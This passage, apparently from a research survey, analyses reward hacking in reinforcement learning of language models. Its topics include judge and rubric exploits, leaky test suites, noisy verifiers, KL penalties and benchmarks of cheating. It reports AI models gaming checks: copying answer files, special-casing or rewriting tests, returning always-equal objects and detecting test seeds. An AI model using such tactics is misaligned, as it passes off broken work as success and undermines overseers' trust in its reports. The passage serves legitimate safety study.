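In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments. The exploits they catalogue include solutions that the policy could recover from the environment, lookup tables, and rewards for constant answers. A rewarded constant answer is the closest counterpart in these tasks to the blank answer that a judge wrongly accepts.

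### Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as naming a certain side effect of a drug. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. A policy can therefore exploit the judge on one criterion and address the rest as intended. No single phrase is likely to satisfy most criteria on most prompts.

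In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models graded the same responses. Every 25 steps, the team counted the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous check but all three frontier models rejected, weighting each criterion by importance.

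| Questions | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

This measure could rise just because real improvements run out, leaving mostly errors among the new acceptances. But under the weak judge, the overall reward also kept rising while the score from the frontier models levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The 14B and 32B policies exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the 7B model.

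Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three families. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic but not the specific point.

These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. So the policies produced more of every kind of exploit, whereas with "Thought Process:" they settled on one. One plausible reason is that all three families reward answers that touch on many points without getting each of them right.

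That habit earns reward even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics. During training, the responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. When given the rubric, the frontier models preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

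Here the fault is in the rubric, so a better judge can't remove it. Writing more also depends very little on the input. Wang and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the typical weaknesses of rubric training, along with flattery and self-praise, which also work regardless of the question.

### Why the reported cases are a biased sample

Most of these exploits use ordinary text or code that the starting policy already writes or knows about, such as stock openings or the command that exits a program. The training reward commonly didn't reveal them, since it rose just as it would have if the policy had been improving. The teams noticed the problem through other measurements, such as response length, a second grader or a stricter test.

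That makes some exploits much easier to notice than others. It is easy to spot a policy that answers almost every question with "Thought Process:". But if a policy has learned one wrong program for one flawed task, its average response length is unchanged and its average reward is almost the same, so its developers have little reason to look further. Published reports would therefore contain few isolated mistakes even if policies learned them often, and their absence from the cases above is only weak evidence that policies rarely learn them.

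Reports also leave out most of the flaws that policies never exploited. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained for programming tasks, is an exception. Its developers searched their environments for loopholes and found many that the policy had not used during training. Huang and colleagues likewise found 11 families of bad answers that the fine-tuned judge sometimes accepted but that were not among the policy's main exploits.

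We can't estimate how likely a policy is to learn to exploit a given flaw from the reported collapses alone, because we don't know how many flaws went unexploited. Experiments with planted flaws, such as those of Wang and colleagues, bring us closer to an estimate because they also record the flaws that the policy did not learn to exploit.

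## Why do isolated grading mistakes rarely become learned behaviour?

Reports of collapsed training runs are poor evidence about isolated mistakes, because a policy that learned one would look almost normal. A fairer test is to train the same model twice, once with a flawed test suite and once with a stricter one, as Zhang did with the short Python exercises mentioned under error B. The flawed suite gave a good deal of undeserved reward but barely harmed the policy's measured performance on new tasks.

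### How often test suites accept wrong programs

These flaws are common. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real Python projects. The patches were meant to pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a task as hackable only if a passing patch also behaved differently from the project's own fix on some input.

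Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both attackers saw the start of the real fix. Without seeing it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but three of the 14 tasks it flagged had passed only with the real fix.

A policy in training mostly finds flaws by chance rather than by searching for them as an attacker does, so Rajan also checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding agent. On a case that the task described, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix, and a language model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. The rates in two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. Rajan makes no claim about how such patches affect a model trained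 on them.

### One set of tasks, two test suites

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of Python exercises. Five runs used the original tests as the verifier, and five used only the extra tests from the much larger extended version. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then tested all the policies on 292 new tasks with the extra tests, and had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points as acceptable.

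The policies trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on the new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Both groups improved on the starting policy by about two points, so the small gap does not mean both failed to learn.

During training, however, reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the extra ones. Almost all of this gap came from false positives, the roughly 8.8% of all responses in those runs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. If the policy had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of its rewards. They made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

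Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the false positives' share of rewards | flat | falling | flat |
| Rank correlation with the audit before training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Audited false positives that were truly wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with accepted programs in which all of those were false positives | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

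The Llama result is less certain than the others. Its scores varied more between runs, and its scores on the new MBPP tasks alone were consistent with a loss of 1.5 points.

### An audit before training

The rank correlations in the table come from a check that Zhang ran before training, which took little compute. For each task, the starting policy wrote 16 programs, and Zhang ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If eight programs pass the original tests and two of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 25%.

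A task's leakiness predicted the share of its rewards that went to false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 that hardly changed when Zhang controlled for difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests of just 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

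Sixteen samples are too few to clear a task, though. Training later turned up false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean.

Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because those tests contain mistakes. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. For "Aaa" the answer is 1, but the extra tests list 0 as the correct answer because their expected values came from a faulty reference program. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and found that 47.57% were actually wrong code. The uncertainty is large, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster on a few tasks. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Using the final estimate, wrong programs that earned reward made up only about 4% of all responses.

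### Selection of existing errors

Zhang considers two explanations for these rewards. Under learned exploitation, the policy writes certain wrong programs more often because they were rewarded. Under selection, the policy keeps making the errors it made before training, and the tests happen to accept some of them. The flat share of false positives favours selection, as do three other observations.

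One reason isolated grading mistakes rarely become learned behaviour is that GRPO can't distinguish a wrong program from a right one if the tests accept both. Suppose a group of eight contains two right programs, two wrong ones that pass and four that fail. The four accepted programs each get an advantage of +1, and the four rejected ones each get −1. A perfect verifier would give the two right programs +1.73 each and all the others −0.58. The flawed tests give the two wrong programs a positive advantage instead of a small negative one, but it is no larger than the advantage the right programs get.

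In the softmax model from earlier, however, if the verifier accepts two behaviours at the same rate, the logit of the more common one rises faster. On a task where the policy usually writes the wrong program, training should therefore reinforce that program. Zhang's data contain many such cases. On tasks where every accepted program in the audit had been wrong, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained even one correct program, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks. Training did favour wrong code on these tasks, but on each one it favoured wrong programs specific to that task.

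Zhang also checked whether the models made these errors before training. On each of 11 tasks, one characteristic wrong output kept earning reward. Zhang sampled new programs from the three starting policies, kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and counted how many gave that output. On nine of the 11 tasks, the output was at least as common among these programs as among the false positives after training. Averaging over the models differently reduced the count to seven. The clearest exception was a task about filtering names, where the output's share rose from 50% to 94.5%. But Zhang had judged that the programs for that task followed the instructions and that the extra tests were wrong.

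If the policy had found one wrong program that earned reward, it should have repeated it, but the 55 truly wrong programs on the task with the most persistent false positives were all different. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 95% of the 2,821 false positives were distinct as text, so a few dozen without a repeat are not very surprising. Two programs can also make the same error with different variable names. Zhang therefore concludes only that the policy had not fixed on one program, not that it had learned nothing.

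A more sensitive test compared the probabilities that the policies assigned to right and wrong programs. After correcting for length, Zhang found no sign that training had raised the probability of the wrong ones more, though the test could not detect differences smaller than about 0.001 to 0.002 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). The test covered only the DeepSeek and Llama models.

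### Mistakes redrawn at each attempt

Random errors can also be harmless because they partly cancel out. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and deliberately corrupted the verdicts. In their main experiment, each time a task came up, they inverted the test results for the whole group of responses with probability p, so that passes became failures and failures became passes.

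The effect on the expected advantage is easy to derive. Let r be a response's reward, between 0 and 1, and let μ be the group's mean. Inversion replaces r with 1 − r and the mean with 1 − μ. The response's distance from the mean becomes

(1 − r) − (1 − μ) = −(r − μ)

The standard deviation stays the same, so inversion changes an advantage A into −A. Averaging over the coin gives

expected advantage = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

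At p = 0.2, the policy receives on average 60% of the correct advantage, and the average points in the right direction for any p below one half. Repetition makes that direction more reliable. If the same group came up ten times with independent coin tosses, the advantages would add up to 6A on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5A. Over 100 repetitions, they would add up to 60A on average, with a standard deviation of 8A.

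| Share of groups inverted | Factor 1 − 2p | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, measured with correct verdicts. Three to six runs per setting are too few to exclude larger losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The factor also doesn't predict learning speed, because GRPO limits the size of each update and the optimiser rescales the gradients.

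How the errors are distributed also matters. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the grades of individual responses instead of whole groups, again at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 instead of 0.883. Inverting individual grades scrambles the ranking within a group, whereas inverting the whole group's grades only reverses it. The 0.863 score comes from two runs.

All of this depends on a new coin toss at every encounter. If the coin is instead tossed once per task and the result is kept, the advantage on an inverted task is −A every time, and ten encounters add up to −10A. The factor 1 − 2p still describes the average over many tasks, so skills that the tasks share can survive the errors. But the policy learns the opposite of what it should about anything specific to an inverted task. A missing test case also persists across encounters, and it produces only false rewards, so no later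 verdict offsets them.

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots, but another of their runs hints at the effect blind spots can have. They replaced the tests with a judge, Qwen3-4B, that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's true score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Policies trained with 40% of groups inverted at random had peaked higher, at about 0.82. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.871. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in how their errors were distributed.

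Zhang's false positives were confined to particular tasks, and the policy encountered each task only a few times. The errors were persistent, so cancelling out over repeated attempts can't explain why they did so little harm.

### Longer runs

Zhang's 2,821 false positives were 8.8% of all responses, which implies about 6,400 responses per run, or 16 per step. With eight responses per group, each step covered two tasks, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times in 400 steps. A flagged task therefore produced roughly seven false rewards per run, spread over various wrong programs. That is close to the 7.7 per mistake in the pooling example, and far below the hundreds that policies had collected before they began exploiting judges.

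Because 400 steps might be too few, Zhang started new 800-step training runs for the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three runs for each combination of model and test suite. The analysis, planned in advance, focused on groups in which every accepted program is a false positive. Only wrong code receives positive advantage in these groups, so exploitation should appear there first. The share of such groups did not grow significantly in any run, while correct programs became steadily more common.

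This is good evidence for the DeepSeek model, because the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. The longer runs also used the same 250 tasks, so each task came up only about six times. A policy trained for dozens of passes over a small set of flawed tasks might still memorise the errors, as models did with wrong answer keys in the experiments described earlier.

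### Larger models and real software projects

A separate team, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), found much the same with a larger model and longer tasks in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They trained Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that repairs bugs in real software projects. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. The team turned confirmed errors into 493 new tests for 143 of its 512 training tasks, then trained the model again. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives.

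On the 143 tasks, the reward was about 13 points lower with the new tests. It fell by almost as much when the team applied the new tests to patches from the earlier runs, which had never used them. The retrained policy had hardly adapted to the new tests, passing them only 0.4 points more often than the old policy in one pair of runs and 1.8 points more often in another. In the earlier runs, the new tests would have rejected about 19% of accepted patches throughout training, similar to the flat trend in the Python exercises.

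On two benchmarks, the new tests changed the score by −0.1 and +1.1 points, both within the variation between runs. These benchmarks can't show whether the policy wrote fewer wrong patches, because their own tests also accept some wrong patches. The runs were also short, at 80 steps, or about two and a half passes over the tasks. Correcting the opposite error, where tests reject correct patches, had a clearer effect. Scores rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points when Zhang and colleagues repaired or replaced the affected tasks.

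Other teams have found that weak tests matter. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that 5,351 of 17,861 tasks gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch, and that strengthening such tests improved their agent's results on new tasks. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this comparison used single runs, but it covered 4,889 tasks, all with loose tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' new tests covered about a quarter of the training set.

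The gain could arise even if the agent had not been learning to cheat. If the tests accept every patch in a group, the group contributes no update. Stricter tests can reject some of those patches, which restores a difference to learn from. Loose tests would then slow legitimate learning without teaching any exploit.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and programming, describes more serious damage. After its developers added unfiltered problems, including some with weak tests, accuracy on separate test problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They attribute the drop to rewards given to wrong programs. Many unrelated grading mistakes would more likely cause a gradual loss, so the sudden drop suggests that the policy had found something that worked on many tasks. The report doesn't identify such an exploit, and the unfiltered problems may have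 had other faults.

### When mistakes stop being isolated

Zhang's experiment gives one sign that the errors may have carried over between tasks. Of the 128 MBPP test tasks, which no policy had trained on, 47 were leaky by the same audit, meaning that the starting policy tended to make errors on them that the original tests would miss. If rewards for careless code on the training tasks had made the policy more careless in general, the effect should appear on these 47 tasks.

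For the Qwen model it did, slightly. The policies trained with the extra tests scored 1.60 points better on these 47 tasks and practically the same on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and without them it was indistinguishable from zero. Zhang had also chosen this comparison after seeing the data, and the result was not consistent across models. With DeepSeek the gap was 1.39 points in the opposite direction, and with Llama it was positive but too uncertain to count as evidence. The evidence for a general habit is therefore weak, although an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of about a point.

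The effect would be stronger only if the flaws followed a common rule. Some of the wrong patches that Rajan found in training data suggest how this could happen. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. The details of each patch are specific to its task, but detecting the test and supplying the expected result could work on any task where the policy can learn or guess what the tests check. Zhang searched the false positives of all three models for such tricks and found none. Most were ordinary attempts at the problem, which are of little use on other problems.

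A leakiness audit scores each task separately, so it can miss a shared rule of this kind. If all 77 flagged tasks had shared the same gap, Zhang's original tests would have rewarded a single habit about 500 times per run.

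## What does an exploit cost, and when is it cheaper than solving the task?

A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't reward saved effort, so an exploit's low cost matters only if it changes something else in training. "Cost" can mean at least five different things, and they don't all affect training in the same way.

| Cost | Effect on training | Separate from discoverability? |
|---|---|---|
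| Several steps that must all go right | The policy rarely produces the whole exploit, and the exploit sometimes fails | partly |
| Departure from the starting policy | A penalty reduces the net reward, if the recipe includes one | no |
| Tokens and reasoning effort | Short responses can get larger updates | yes |
| Lost format or length rewards | The exploit earns less in total | yes |
| Honest reward given up | The exploit has to beat a higher average | yes |

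### Steps that must all go right

Suppose a trick takes k actions, the policy takes each of them 10% of the time, and the verifier rewards only the complete trick. The policy then produces the trick about once in 10^k attempts. With 256 responses per training step, a two-action trick appears about 2.6 times per training step, a four-action trick once in 39 training steps, and a six-action trick once in about 3,900. If an audit measures how often the policy produces the complete trick, that rate already reflects the number of actions required.

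Partial reward lets the policy learn a long exploit in stages, which takes far fewer attempts than finding it all at once. Each new stage then appears in about one response in ten, so a six-stage exploit takes six searches of about ten attempts each, with some training in between, instead of one search of about a million attempts.

The number of steps in an exploit still matters after the policy has found it, because any step can fail. If each step works 95% of the time, a six-step exploit succeeds 74% of the time. Honest solutions are usually longer, and at the same reliability a 20-step solution succeeds only 36% of the time, so the exploit spreads under the growth condition. If training raises the reliability of the honest steps to 98.5%, the two succeed about equally often. This part of the cost is separate from discoverability, since it changes how often each behaviour earns reward rather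 than how often the policy tries it. Some of the biases in rubric training were hard to exploit reliably, such as the format that Qwen3-4B often failed to produce.

### Departure from the starting policy

Some recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. Training then maximises

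Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the new probability of response y, π₀(y) is its starting probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy, with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

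π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now suppose an exploit starts with probability p and earns Δ more reward than everything else. Z cancels out of the ratio, and the exploit's odds at the optimum are

p/(1 − p) × exp(Δ/β)

The exploit takes half of the probability when these odds equal 1, which happens at

Δ = β ln((1 − p)/p)

With β = 0.04 and a starting probability of one in a million, the required gain is about 0.55.

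| Starting probability | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.014 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.016 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an exploit can gain at most 1, so at β = 0.1 an exploit rarer than about one in 22,000 can't reach half of the probability, however long training lasts. GRPO weakens this limit because it divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation stays near 0.4, the required gain of 0.55 falls to about 0.22.

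For a given β, this cost depends only on the starting probability, so it restates discoverability on a logarithmic scale. An exploit that starts at one in a million needs twice the gain of one that starts at one in a thousand, but it takes about a thousand times as many samples to appear. For error C, the elaborate trick that starts at one in ten million, the gain is 0.8 on tasks where honest work succeeds 20% of the time. That exceeds the 0.64 required at β = 0.04, so the trick would make up 98% of the optimal policy's responses, although in practice the policy would probably never sample it during training.

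The penalty also applies when the policy learns to solve the task. Li and colleagues point out that, at the optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting policy, whether or not they are correct. In their multiplication experiment, when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without the penalty reduced the share of false positives below its starting level. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share to that level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Moya and colleagues point out more generally that such a penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, so it can't guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct responses.

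A penalty can also be too weak to prevent an exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B learned to exploit the judge they were trained against. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at all four penalties tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). The formula predicts this for an exploit that was fairly common at the start, since one that begins at 2% needs a gain of only 0.39 even at β = 0.1.

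Many current recipes have no such penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the projects that removed it, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty was meant to keep the policy close to the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier seems not to need that protection. But a rule can also be accurate on the starting policy's usual responses and wrong on unusual ones, and exploits depend on such errors.

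### How length changes the update

When the reward is 0 or 1, a long response doesn't lower the policy's reward unless it hits the output limit. If 30% of attempts hit the limit and half of the finished solutions are right, a policy that honestly tries to solve the task succeeds only 35% of the time. Below the limit, length affects training through how the trainer averages the loss.

GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. Liu and colleagues show that each token in a short response therefore counts for more. This favours short responses among those accepted and long ones among those rejected, since a longer response spreads the penalty over more tokens. The alternative is to average over all tokens at once. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes DAPO, a GRPO variant, as giving equal weight to every token in every response.

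Take an exploit of 10 tokens and a correct solution of 1,000, both accepted and with the same advantage.

| | Exploit, 10 tokens | Solution, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging: weight of each token | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Per-response averaging: weight of the response | 50% | 50% |
| Per-token averaging: weight of each token | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Per-token averaging: weight of the response | 1% | 99% |

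The weight of a single token is the more useful number, because the policy often chooses between the exploit and solving the task in one or two tokens near the start. Per-response averaging gives the exploit's token there a hundred times the weight of the solution's, while per-token averaging weights them equally.

This changes how fast an exploit spreads but not whether it does. Suppose the policy chooses at the fork between an exploit of length L_e, which the verifier accepts at rate a, and honest work of length L_h, which it accepts at rate b. If honest successes and failures are equally long, the gap between the two logits changes in proportion to

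p(1 − p)(a − b) × [(1 − p)/L_e + p/L_h]

The bracket is always positive, so the direction depends only on whether a exceeds b. While p is small, the speed is proportional to 1/L_e. A 10-token exploit therefore starts out 50 times faster than a 500-token exploit that is equally common and equally successful. The real ratio is probably smaller, because the optimiser rescales the gradients.

Per-token averaging removes the advantage of short exploits at the fork, but it also makes updates stronger as the exploit becomes more common. In a group with one 10-token exploit and seven 1,000-token solutions, each token has a weight of 1/7,010. With seven exploits and one solution, the weight is 1/1,070. Liu and colleagues' own correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very hard questions. In a group of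 eight, a lone accepted response gets 2.6 times the advantage it would get if three others were also accepted under GRPO, and 1.75 times under Dr. GRPO.

In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter. Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of another algorithm, PPO, and found length normalisation in all of them. It is less clear how much this normalisation matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is small in GRPO, because the contributions of accepted and rejected responses roughly balance, and larger in a variant called GSPO. Both papers studied ordinary reasoning rather than exploits, so the 50-fold difference is still an untested prediction.

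### Rewards that the exploit gives up

Many recipes add a small reward for the right format. Suppose it is worth 0.2, honest responses always earn it, and blank answers never do. A judge that accepts blanks on 60% of tasks gives them an average reward of 0.6, while honest attempts earn their success rate plus 0.2. Honest attempts therefore earn more than blanks once they succeed more than 40% of the time, compared with 60% without the format reward. If the policy learns to write the required tags with nothing between them, the threshold returns to 60%.

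Extra rewards can also reinforce wrong answers. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when every response in a group is wrong, GRPO computes the advantage from whatever rewards remain. If two of eight wrong answers earn a bonus of 0.1 for being short, each gets an advantage of +1.73. Two correct answers among six wrong ones would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even without a faulty verifier, a policy can concentrate on the easier format reward, or keep improving on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones.

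A policy that exploits a verifier gives up the reward it would have earned from honest work, and this is usually its largest loss. If honest work succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and the verifier accepts blank answers 60% of the time, submitting a blank earns 0.2 less than honest work on an easy task and 0.55 more on a hard one. With equal numbers of each, honest work earns 0.425 on average, and submitting blanks everywhere earns 0.6. Working on the easy tasks and leaving the hard ones blank earns the most, 0.7. A policy that can tell easy tasks from hard ones should therefore learn to exploit only on the hard ones, and its accuracy on easy tasks would do little to reveal the exploit.

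A policy that can solve a task well may still abandon that ability for an exploit that always works. In Countdown-Code, the exploits worked on every problem, while the best honest policy reached a reward of about 0.78. Khalifa and colleagues report that models capable of the arithmetic stopped doing it and used the exploit instead.

### Measuring reasoning effort

Response length is a poor measure of effort, since a policy can copy an answer and then write a page of plausible reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead measure how early the policy could have earned its reward. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the written reasoning at several points, forces the policy to answer immediately and records the expected reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A policy that can give a rewarded answer after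 a tenth of its reasoning scores about 0.9, and one that needs nine tenths scores about 0.1.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the problem's ID number was the answer. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and the policy learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its result. As a policy began to exploit the hidden answer, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a policy trained without the loophole stayed flat. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting policy changed in much the same way for both policies, so neither measure revealed the exploit.

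Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with language models that read the reasoning. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model. On programming tasks with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored below 0.1. The evidence that exploits take less effort partly reflects the study's design, because the team chose loopholes that were easy to use. A policy's TRACE score can also rise without an exploit, for example when the policy keeps writing after it has found the answer. The team suggests checking for this on questions known to have no loophole.

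They also made one exploit harder to use without changing the task, by replacing the direct answer in the hint with a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. With the direct hint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional calculation step delayed learning, but all four runs ended with a reward near 1. This fits the growth laws, because a longer hint makes the first successes rarer but still works almost every time once the policy has learned to use it. However, even the three-step hint was much easier than the mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't cover an exploit that is as hard as solving the task.

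### Hard and impossible tasks

Benchmarks address this question by making the task harder to solve honestly while leaving the exploit unchanged. They test trained models, so they measure how a model tends to behave rather than how it learned that behavior.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tool-use tasks in a standard and a hard version. One task was to extract records from a 50-megabyte log. The honest route took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two. Across the benchmark, successful honest solutions took a median of 12 calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. If every call had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, an honest solution of median length would succeed 89% of the time in the standard version and 79% in the hard one, while a two-call exploit would succeed 98% of the time in both.

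| Model | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose in all 13 models, although the increases from zero are too small to be meaningful individually. The hard version also had tighter time limits and more hidden checks, so the number of calls may not be the only cause. *Coding or Cheating?* tested newer models and found few attempts to recover the answer on easy problems, while more models tended to try on harder ones. Lyu and colleagues found a related effect in training, where their judges pushed the policy more strongly toward exploits on hard problems.

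Project size has a similar effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results varied widely. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The paper counts the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tried honestly and failed to make the features work together would leave the same gap. One clear exploit was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Writing it took many tokens, but far less skill than writing a working compiler.

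The extreme case is a task with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, and told models to follow the instructions, so any program that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of real software tasks when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. The second rate may be lower because the exploit is harder. A program can satisfy one wrong value with a single special case, but to satisfy contradictory tests it has to change the tests, count how many times it has been called, or return an object that compares equal to anything.

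However, getting no reward for honest work wasn't enough by itself to make models cheat often. On short contest problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Those problems had a simpler setup and no tools, so the task type isn't the only difference. Models also cheated less when they had an easy alternative, which was to stop and flag the task for a person. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

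Making a task harder doesn't make an exploit more attractive if the exploit requires solving the task first. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems with one wrong test, and a program had to pass that test and all the correct ones. The easy problems had one of the highest average exploit rates of the study's eight settings, plausibly because models could solve them and then add a special case for the wrong test. On a hard problem, the same exploit takes at least as much work as most of the honest solution.

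An exploit that is easy to carry out can still take some reasoning to find. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both high and low reasoning effort exploited the tasks more often at high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them.

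## Does an exploit spread more easily when it accompanies correct work?

A policy that submits a blank answer gives up the reward it could have earned by solving the problem, but other exploits can accompany a solution. If a verifier accepts any response that contains the word "Certainly", the policy can open with that word and still do the arithmetic. This exploit adds one word to the response, and correct answers help it spread, an effect that the three conditions don't cover.

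An exploit can spread along with correct work under GRPO because every token in a response gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that a correct answer therefore reinforces irrelevant opening words as well as the step that solved the problem. A phrase that is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones should spread even under a perfect verifier.

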